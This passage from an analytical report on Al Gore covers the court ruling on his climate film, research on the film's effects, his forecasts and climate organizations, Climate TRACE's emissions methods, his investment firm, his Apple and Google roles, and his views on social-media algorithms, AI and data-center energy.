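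Press reports made the ruling sound harsher than it was. ABC News' *An Inconvenient Verdict for Al Gore* (2007) reported that Burton had found the screenings unlawful, and credited him with the phrase "apocalyptic vision", which came from Dimmock's lawyer. Burton made no order against the government, because it had agreed to send schools printed guidance covering all nine points. But he concluded that the original package, with weaker guidance that was only available online, would have broken the law if Dimmock hadn't sued.

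Gore's spokeswoman, Kalee Kreider, told ABC News that Gore was "deeply gratified" that the court had upheld his main thesis. She said that the judge had disputed only a handful of the film's thousands of facts, that peer-reviewed studies supported those too, and that the court had misquoted the film in a couple of places. It is fair to point out that the judge disputed few of the facts, but that doesn't make the claim about the islanders correct.

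### What viewers did afterwards

In the months after the film's release, the share of Americans who attributed global warming to human activity rose from 41 to 50 percent in Pew Research Center polls, according to The Conversation. Other news that year could have contributed to the rise, so the polls don't show that the film caused it. By October 2009 the share had fallen to 36 percent.

Surveys of viewers measure the film's own effect more directly. Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, compared answers from before and after a viewing in two groups, moviegoers and students. After watching, people knew more about the causes of warming, worried more about it and were more willing to cut their emissions. A month later, that willingness had not necessarily led to action. British moviegoers also reported more concern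 and motivation right after the film, but the increase had disappeared 10 to 14 weeks later. They had been unusually worried about the climate before seeing the film, so it was partly reaching people who already shared its concern.

Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, used purchases of carbon offsets instead of survey answers to test whether the film changed behavior. A carbon offset is a voluntary payment toward projects such as wind farms or tree planting, which should cancel out some of the buyer's emissions. Jacobsen obtained records of 12,902 offsets that the nonprofit Carbonfund sold between March 2006 and March 2008, and a list of the 1,389 zip codes where the film had played. Jacobsen then compared zip codes within 10 miles of a showing with those farther away. If the film changed behavior, the gap in purchases between the two groups should have widened in June and July 2006,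 when the film made 82 percent of its American box office.

Offset purchases near the theaters rose by 50 percent relative to purchases elsewhere, then returned to the usual pattern by the third month. Most of the offsets covered one year, so people whose habits had changed should have bought again in the summer of 2007, but Jacobsen found little evidence that they did.

This is the best study of the film's effect on behavior because it uses real payments and a comparison group. It can't rule out that people in places with such theaters also reacted more strongly to other climate news that summer. The nearby zip codes averaged only about 450 purchases a month over the whole period, which suggests that the film produced at most a few hundred extra sales through Carbonfund, at roughly $100 each. Offsets are also an easy case for finding an effect, since hardly anyone buys one without being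 worried about the climate. Jacobsen chose them partly because an effect on something like electricity use would have been too small to detect.

### The forecasts

In CNA's *‘We need to stop using the sky as an open sewer’* (2026), Gore called the film's predictions "exactly accurate". Some have held up well. According to ABC News' *'Scientists were dead right'* (2026), Gore forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 500 parts per million within 50 years. It was about 380 in 2006 and is now above 430; a steady climb toward 500 would have brought it to 428. Gore told the interviewer that renewable energy had kept the world from reaching 500. But his deadline is still 30 years away, and so far the concentration has risen at least as fast as he predicted.

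He also warned that warmer oceans would make hurricanes more destructive, and the evidence for that has become stronger. In the sequel, Gore presents Hurricane Sandy, which flooded the World Trade Center site in 2012, as vindication of the first film's most criticized scene, which shows Manhattan flooding. But the narration of that scene, which Burton quotes at length, is about the melting of Greenland and West Antarctica and never mentions a storm.

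Gore's worst forecast was about Arctic sea ice. At the UN climate talks in Copenhagen in December 2009, he cited the work of Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Gore said some of the models suggested a 75 percent chance that the Arctic would be completely ice-free during part of the summer within five to seven years. Maslowski told *The Times* of London that it was unclear where this figure had come from, and that he would never estimate a probability so precisely. Gore's office replied that Maslowski had given it as a "ballpark figure" in a conversation several years earlier.

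The deadline fell between 2014 and 2016. The ice shrank to about 5.0 million square kilometers in September 2014 and 4.2 million in September 2016. Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when its ice covers less than 1 million. The lowest minimum up to 2025 was 3.4 million, in 2012, and the 2025 minimum was about 4.6 million.

ABC News attributes a five-year forecast to the film, but it seems to have confused the film with Gore's later speeches. In the film, Gore says the summer ice could disappear in 50 to 70 years. He now complains that critics "cherry-picked" the date. The Arctic has changed drastically, losing more than 95 percent of its oldest, thickest ice since the 1980s. But Gore chose to give a number and a deadline, and the scientist he cited didn't stand behind the number. He would have done better to keep to the film's forecast.

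### The Climate Reality Project

Gore founded two organizations in 2006, partly with profits from the film and its book. The Alliance for Climate Protection, based in California, ran advertising and lobbied for legislation. The Climate Project, based in Nashville, taught volunteers to give their own version of Gore's slide show. They merged in 2010 and became The Climate Reality Project in 2011, with Gore as chairman.

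The training is still the group's most distinctive activity. Volunteers, often at their own expense, attend an event lasting a few days, where Gore presents the latest slides and they learn to give talks and organize campaigns at home. By 2025 the group had held 60 of these events, for people from 154 countries. Harrison (2009), a trained presenter, argued in *How “Inconvenient” is Al Gore's Climate Message?* that the guidelines followed marketing principles, which could not bring about the far-reaching changes that global warming requires.

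The group's audience figures are large, but they count different things. By 2009, about 3,000 volunteers had given 70,000 talks to 7.3 million people, or about 100 listeners per talk. The annual online broadcast, *24 Hours of Reality*, drew 14 million separate viewers in 2012, while the 400 million given for 2017 was a "potential reach", meaning people who could have watched. Inside Climate News' *20 Years After ‘An Inconvenient Truth,’ Al Gore Grapples*, an interview from May 2026, puts the network at over 4.5 million people. Only a small fraction of them can have taken the training.

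None of these numbers shows that a government changed its policy. The Alliance made the clearest attempt to change policy in 2008, when it announced a $300 million advertising campaign whose aims included a federal climate law. The House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. The recession and the Senate's rules probably mattered more than any advertisement. Congress passed a major package of clean-energy subsidies in 2022 and cut much of it back in 2025. Climate Reality supported the package, but so did unions, companies and most of the environmental movement, which makes its contribution very hard to isolate. Gore's volunteers probably helped to keep people talking about climate change in many places, but the case for a direct effect on policy is weak.

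### Climate TRACE

Gore's other large project measures emissions. Countries report their own emissions to the UN, often years late, and many developing countries report rarely. In 2019 the nonprofits WattTime and Carbon Tracker, with money from Google's charitable arm, set out to estimate power plants' emissions from satellite images. Gore helped expand this into Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups, companies and nonprofits that began work in 2020 and tracks emissions from the whole economy.

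Most of the satellites involved don't measure carbon dioxide directly, because the gas from one chimney soon blends into the large amount already in the air. For power plants, Climate TRACE looks for signs of activity instead, such as the plume of water vapor over a cooling tower. The researchers train a machine-learning model on images of plants whose actual output is public, mainly in rich countries. The model then estimates how hard other plants are running, and a calculation turns this into emissions:

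emissions = capacity × hours × share of capacity in use × carbon dioxide per unit of electricity

A 1,000-megawatt coal plant that runs at 60 percent of capacity and emits 0.95 tonnes per megawatt-hour would emit about 5 million tonnes in a year. If the plant actually ran at 40 percent, that estimate would be 50 percent too high, so the result depends heavily on the capacity figure the model derives from the images. Estimates for other sectors use different signals, such as heat from steelworks, and those for many smaller sources rely on standard averages.

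Climate TRACE's first inventory, in 2021, gave national totals. By November 2024 the database covered more than 660 million individual sources, and in 2025 the coalition moved to monthly updates. The database is far more detailed than any official inventory, but its accuracy varies. In 2024 a team led by Kevin Gurney of Northern Arizona University published an independent check of the power-plant data, using its own database of American emissions. Climate TRACE's estimates based on satellite images and machine learning agreed well with the team's figures. For most plants, though, Climate TRACE had applied average operating rates, which produced large errors. The same group later found that Climate TRACE's figures for vehicle emissions in American cities were far below its own. Gurney's database competes to some extent with Climate TRACE, but these findings are a reason to check which method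 produced a figure before using it for a particular plant or city.

### A positive tipping point?

In September 2026 Gore told Borenstein (*Former VP Al Gore*, 2026) that there was "a possibility" that historians would see 2026 as the start of a "positive tipping point", meaning the point when clean energy becomes so cheap that it replaces fossil fuels largely on its own, as cellphones replaced landlines. He thought there was a good chance that the world's use of coal, oil and gas was peaking.

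He has plenty of evidence for the first half of this. By his figures, renewables now receive 65 percent of the world's energy investment, up from 45 percent ten years ago, and supply 91 percent of new US generation. About 30 percent of the new cars sold worldwide in 2026 will be electric. Gore also told Thompson (2026), in *2026 could be the turning point on climate action, Al Gore says*, that solar had overtaken coal in both China and the United States for the first time, though in the United States this was true only for the month of May.

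But most of these figures measure what is new, and the climate responds to total emissions. Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, agreed with Gore about the growth of clean energy but told Borenstein that so far it has largely met additional demand: "We are not yet bending the curve on oil, gas and coal." Bill Hare of the research group Climate Analytics was also generally optimistic, but feared that change was too slow and that the fossil fuel industry was holding it back. Growing demand from data centers makes it harder to cut emissions, and the Trump administration has taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Thompson puts warming since the film's release at about 0.7°C, and the UN now expects the world to pass the 1.5°C limit that governments set in Paris.

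Gore also announced a turning point in 2014, in a *Rolling Stone* article called "The Turning Point". He was right that solar power would keep getting cheaper, but by 2025 the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were several percent higher than in 2014. The case for a turning point is stronger in 2026 because clean energy is now big enough to cover most of the growth in electricity demand. Several years of falling emissions would confirm it.

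## Investor, Apple director and Google adviser: company filings and statements on AI

Gore has also invested in the changes he forecasts. In 2004, he founded Generation Investment Management in London with David Blood, the former head of Goldman Sachs's asset management business, and several other partners. The firm practices sustainable investing, choosing investments partly by how a company affects, and is affected by, environmental and social conditions. Gore has chaired the firm from the start, while others choose the shares. According to Bloomberg's *Top-Paid Partner at Al Gore Fund Got $19.5 Million Bonus in 2024* (2025), the firm made just over £157 million in profit in 2024 and paid its top-earning partner, whom it did not name, £14.4 million.

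### How Generation picks companies

The main fund, Global Equity, buys shares in listed companies around the world. Generation Investment Management's July *Global Equity Quarterly Investor Letter* (2026) describes how the fund's managers choose them. They look for a company that earns more on its capital than the capital costs, can keep doing so for many years, and has room to reinvest the profits at the same rate of return. Sustainability matters most to how long the returns last, because a company whose profits depend on pollution, for instance, could lose them when the law changes.

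Companies that pass this test join a "Focus List", which had 106 companies in mid-2026. The managers wait for an attractive price before buying, and held only 31 of the 106 at that time. One of the 31 is West Pharmaceutical Services, which makes rubber stoppers and seals for injectable drugs. Its parts account for about 0.4 percent of a drug's cost, but a faulty one can harm patients, so customers have little reason to risk a cheaper supplier. West's products contain PFAS, or "forever chemicals", and Generation has pressed it to find substitutes.

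Generation also votes against directors. It first wrote to the chipmaker Texas Instruments about climate policy in 2020, and opposed the re-election of the chipmaker's lead independent director in 2023 and 2024. In December 2024 Texas Instruments agreed to set an emissions target. Generation presents this as a success, though Texas Instruments may also have had other reasons.

### Returns and shrinking assets

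From its start in 2005 to June 30, 2026, the fund returned 10.9 percent a year after fees, against 9.1 percent for its benchmark, a market index. Over 21 years, $100 would grow to about $880 at the fund's rate and $620 at the benchmark's. This is a very good long-term record, but much of the lead dates from the early years. In 2015 *The Atlantic* reported that the fund had returned 12.1 percent a year before fees over its first decade, when the benchmark returned 7 percent.

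The fund was already behind the market in July 2024, when Generation Investment Management said one reason was that the fund did not own the chipmaker Nvidia. The fund suffered again in early 2026, when investors sold shares in software companies because they feared that AI tools would take their business. Microsoft, the fund's largest holding, fell by around 20 percent.

The fund's assets under management, the total value of the money it invests for clients, shrank quickly:

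| Date | Global Equity assets |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $21.0 billion |
| March 31, 2026 | $16.0 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | $14.5 billion |

Generation Investment Management published the first figure in January and the second in April, both times without separating client withdrawals from changes in share prices. The firm as a whole managed $22.9 billion in June 2026, compared with about $33 billion reported by Bloomberg ten months earlier.

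The managers call the market an anomaly. The ten largest US companies now make up 42 percent of the S&P 500, up from 27 percent at the height of the dot-com bubble, and the steady, profitable companies that Generation prefers have had their worst relative performance on record. The managers may be right, but most fund managers who fall behind say something similar. The fund also invested in AI, with about a third of its portfolio involved in building AI infrastructure at the start of the year. The Swiss bank Lombard Odier offers a fund that Generation manages. The bank's *Q2 performance and portfolio positioning* lists the chip manufacturer TSMC and Schneider Electric among the holdings that helped most in the second quarter of 2026, and Intuit, Microsoft and SAP among those that hurt. The choice of AI-related companies therefore also affected performance.

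Blood admitted in Generation Investment Management's *Senior Partner Letter 2026* that sustainable investing alone "is not delivering real-world impacts at the scale or the pace required". He acknowledged that some of the firm's strategies had underperformed, but said that sustainable investing had recovered from two earlier pauses, in 2011–12 and 2017–18.

Buying existing shares has limited impact because the money goes to another investor, not to the company. Generation's portfolio emits 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide per million dollars of revenue, against 90 for the benchmark, counting only companies' own operations and purchased energy. The fund could improve that figure by selling its shares in a polluting company to someone else, without reducing that company's emissions. Generation has a better chance of changing emissions through its shareholder votes and the private funds that give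 growing companies new capital.

### Apple

Gore joined Apple's board in March 2003. His best-documented work there was a 2006 inquiry into stock options. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. If a company backdates the grant to a day when the shares were cheaper, the employee starts with a gain, and the company overstates its profits unless it records the cost. Many American companies were under investigation for backdating at the time.

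Apple appointed Gore to lead a two-member committee to examine its stock option grants, with Jerome York, another outside director. Working with independent lawyers, they found that 6,428 grants had the wrong dates, and Apple lowered its reported past profits by $84 million. A 2001 grant of 7.5 million options to Steve Jobs, the chief executive, had been recorded as approved at a board meeting that never happened. The committee concluded that Jobs had known of or recommended some favorable grant dates, but had not profited from those grants or understood how they affected the accounts. It found no misconduct by current managers but raised serious concerns about two former officers.

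In 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued two former executives, the general counsel Nancy Heinen and the finance chief Fred Anderson, who both settled without admitting wrongdoing. It took no action against Apple, citing the company's cooperation. The committee's conclusion about Jobs is more open to question. Anderson said he had warned Jobs about the accounting, and both committee members served on the board with Jobs, the chief executive they were judging. Gore had at least joined the board after the grants, whereas York had been a director since 1997.

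The directorship made Gore rich. In January 2013 he used options to buy 59,000 shares for about $440,000, when they were worth almost $30 million. Apple reported his holding in its proxy statements, which US public companies file before their annual meetings to list their directors and the directors' pay and shares. In his last years on the board he held just under half a million shares, worth more than $80 million when he left.

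Under Apple's guidelines, directors should generally not stand for re-election after turning 75. Gore turned 75 in March 2023 and retired at the next annual meeting, in February 2024. During Gore's 21 years on the board, Apple left the US Chamber of Commerce over climate policy in 2009, and by 2018 it was buying enough renewable power to cover its offices, stores and data centers. Gore presumably encouraged these changes, but boards deliberate in private, so there is no good way to separate his influence from that of Apple's executives.

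### Google, Kleiner Perkins and Current TV

Much less is known about Gore's work for Google. He became an adviser in 2001, when Google was a private company with a few hundred employees, and Apple described him as a "senior advisor" to Google when it announced his appointment as a director in 2003. Press reports later valued his Google stock options at more than $30 million. Google did not have to disclose his duties or pay because he was neither a director nor a senior executive there. Recent biographies of Gore usually omit the role, but neither Gore nor Google seems to have announced that it ended, so it is unclear whether he is still an adviser.

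Gore's positions at Apple and Google became awkward to combine when Google's Android phones began competing with the iPhone. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 for that reason. Gore stayed on the board, and there is no public evidence that he passed information between the companies.

In November 2007 Gore also became a partner at Kleiner Perkins, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that was investing heavily in clean energy. He promised his salary to his advocacy group, the Alliance for Climate Protection.

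Gore tried to put his ideas about media into practice with Current TV. He and the businessman Joel Hyatt bought a small cable news channel in 2004 and relaunched it the next year with short videos, many made by viewers. It never drew a large audience. In January 2013 they sold it to Al Jazeera for a reported $500 million, of which Gore's share was about $100 million before tax. Critics pointed out that Qatar, a major gas exporter, funded Al Jazeera. Gore defended the buyer as a respected news organization with good climate coverage, which was a fair description of its journalism but did not address the criticism of its funding.

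### From television to "artificial insanity"

Gore had studied television's effect on the presidency in his Harvard thesis, and he returned to the subject in *The Assault on Reason* (2007). He argues that American democracy had depended on print, which ordinary people could both read and write, and that television, which replaced it, sends messages in only one direction. Because airtime is expensive, politicians had to raise money for 30-second advertisements, and people with money gained influence over what everyone else heard. Gore believed this had weakened public reasoning, including the debate before the Iraq War, and hoped the Internet would let citizens answer back.

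*The Future* (2013) is less hopeful. Gore still expected the Internet to help reform politics, but he wrote that special interests had "hacked" American democracy. He worried about companies collecting personal data. He also described "robosourcing", the replacement of workers by machines and software, which he expected to spread from factories to professional work.

In a December 2023 interview during the UN climate talks in Dubai, Gore called social media algorithms "the digital equivalent of AR-15s" and said they should be banned. He meant recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees next. He said they pull people down rabbit holes into an echo chamber, and that those who spend too long there come to hold false beliefs, which he called "artificial insanity".

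Two recent experiments tested parts of this. In one, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues had almost 9,000 people use a site that looked like YouTube and showed real videos from it. The researchers made the recommendations balanced, slanted or increasingly extreme. Even the heavy-handed versions had little effect on people's opinions about policy. This experiment tested the rabbit hole more directly than the other, but the exposure was short, and Gore's claim concerns people who spend a long time there.

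In a longer experiment on X, published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved toward conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Those who switched the algorithm off didn't move back, probably because it had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. Neither change made users significantly more hostile to the other party.

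An algorithm can shift political opinions, but these changes are modest and far from "insanity". The X result also weakens the case for a ban as a quick remedy, because users would keep following the accounts the algorithm had led them to.

### What Gore says about AI

In Congress, Gore mostly treated AI as something to fund. In spring 2026, he called it "the most consequential technology ever" at HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco. At an investors' conference in Berlin that year, he warned that AI would challenge "civilization models" as well as business models. ImpactAlpha's *Generation Investment Management seeks to stamp AI with a mandate for sustainability* also reports his complaint that developing countries receive just 2 percent of AI investment while models learn mainly from Western data, which he called "an exotic form of colonialism".

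Gore claims that the leading AI models have developed something close to a sense of self. According to the business magazine Worth, he bases this on the work of Ilya Prigogine, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for studying systems that energy flows through. Such systems can form new patterns on their own. For example, oil heated from below in a pan can form regular circulating cells. Gore thinks that a large enough flow of information has reorganized AI models in a similar way.

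This is a weak argument. Many systems, including the oil, organize themselves without acquiring a self, and Prigogine's theory gives no test for which ones do acquire one. Developers train models on human writing and then train them to speak as a consistent character, so a model would talk about itself fluently whether or not it had a sense of self. Gore could still be right about the models, but the evidence would have to come from studying the models themselves.

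Gore expects AI to eliminate much office and professional work and finds it "amazing that so little is being done". He compared this with the 1990s, when he thinks the mistake was failing to prepare for the consequences of globalization. This is partly self-criticism, since he defended the North American Free Trade Agreement in a televised debate with Ross Perot in 1993. The Clinton administration set up a program to retrain workers who lost their jobs because of the agreement, but it was small. The comparison is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how many jobs AI will replace or how fast.

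Gore also wants AI companies to publish their constitutions, written statements of how their models should behave and why. He recommended Anthropic's as an example. Worth reports that most leading developers keep theirs private, but OpenAI has published a comparable document, its Model Spec, since 2024. Publication lets outsiders check a model's behavior against its developer's promises, but it doesn't ensure that the model keeps them, so the proposal's value depends on subsequent testing.

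### Data centers and Gore's financial interest

Gore worries less about AI's electricity use than many environmentalists do. Begeek's *L’essor des data centers pour l'IA relance le débat sur l’énergie* (2026) reports his view that AI data centers emit only a fraction of what the world's open landfills do. He opposes building new gas plants for them and wants them to run on renewable power. He also believes AI can help reduce emissions if governments and companies manage it well, and he cites Climate TRACE as a climate project that depends on it.

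The climate analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) replied that landfills are a misleading comparison because they emit so much, perhaps the equivalent of a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Many worthwhile climate measures would look unimportant next to that. He added that if developers built all the gas plants they have planned for data centers, the emissions would match those of the whole British economy.

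Gore's comparison holds for now. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put emissions from data centers' electricity at about 180 million tonnes in 2024. But Joshi is right that the growth matters more than the present total. The IEA expects data centers to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice the recent figure of 415. LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) reports that the 400 largest American data centers already emit more in a year than Denmark.

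A company can buy solar power produced in another region during the day and use it to report zero emissions for electricity its data centers use at night, even if that electricity came from coal or gas. Matching each hour's use with clean power from the same grid would prevent this. Google reached 65 percent by this stricter measure in 2025. Generation supports hourly matching as a long-term goal but has asked for a gradual transition, because strict rules could discourage companies from funding clean energy in poorer countries with dirtier grids, where their money might do more good.

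The IEA is also cautious about the benefits of AI. In *Energy and AI* (2025), it estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 percent in 2035, several times what data centers emit. However, it saw no momentum toward such wide use, and warned that without it the savings could be marginal. Cheaper, more efficient services can also increase demand and cancel part of the gain. The climate benefit Gore hopes for is therefore possible, but the IEA doesn't expect it by default.

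Gore has a financial interest in AI through Generation, which holds about 30 AI-related companies, including the drug-research firm BenchSci and the mental-health service Spring Health. It also holds Weka, whose software reduces the energy needed for data storage, and OneTrust, which helps companies manage AI risks and comply with regulations. Just Climate, part of the same group, has co-led an investment in a Brazilian data center developer. Some of these businesses would profit from the expansion of AI, and others from the rules and efficiency standards that Gore recommends.

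Generation is open about these investments and argues that they serve its purpose. Lila Preston, who helps run its growth fund, says that investors can steer AI toward social benefits and that the firm has 20 years' experience with problems of this kind. Gore answered a similar charge about clean energy at a congressional hearing in 2009, when Representative Marsha Blackburn asked whether he would profit from climate legislation. He said he was putting his money where his mouth was, and told her that if she thought greed explained his 30 years of work on the issue, "you don't know me".

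Gore held hearings on global warming more than 20 years before he founded Generation, which supports him on that point but doesn't show whether his current judgments are right. His reassurances about data centers deserve closer checking than his warnings about jobs and social media, because Generation has more to gain if investors and the public accept the reassurances.
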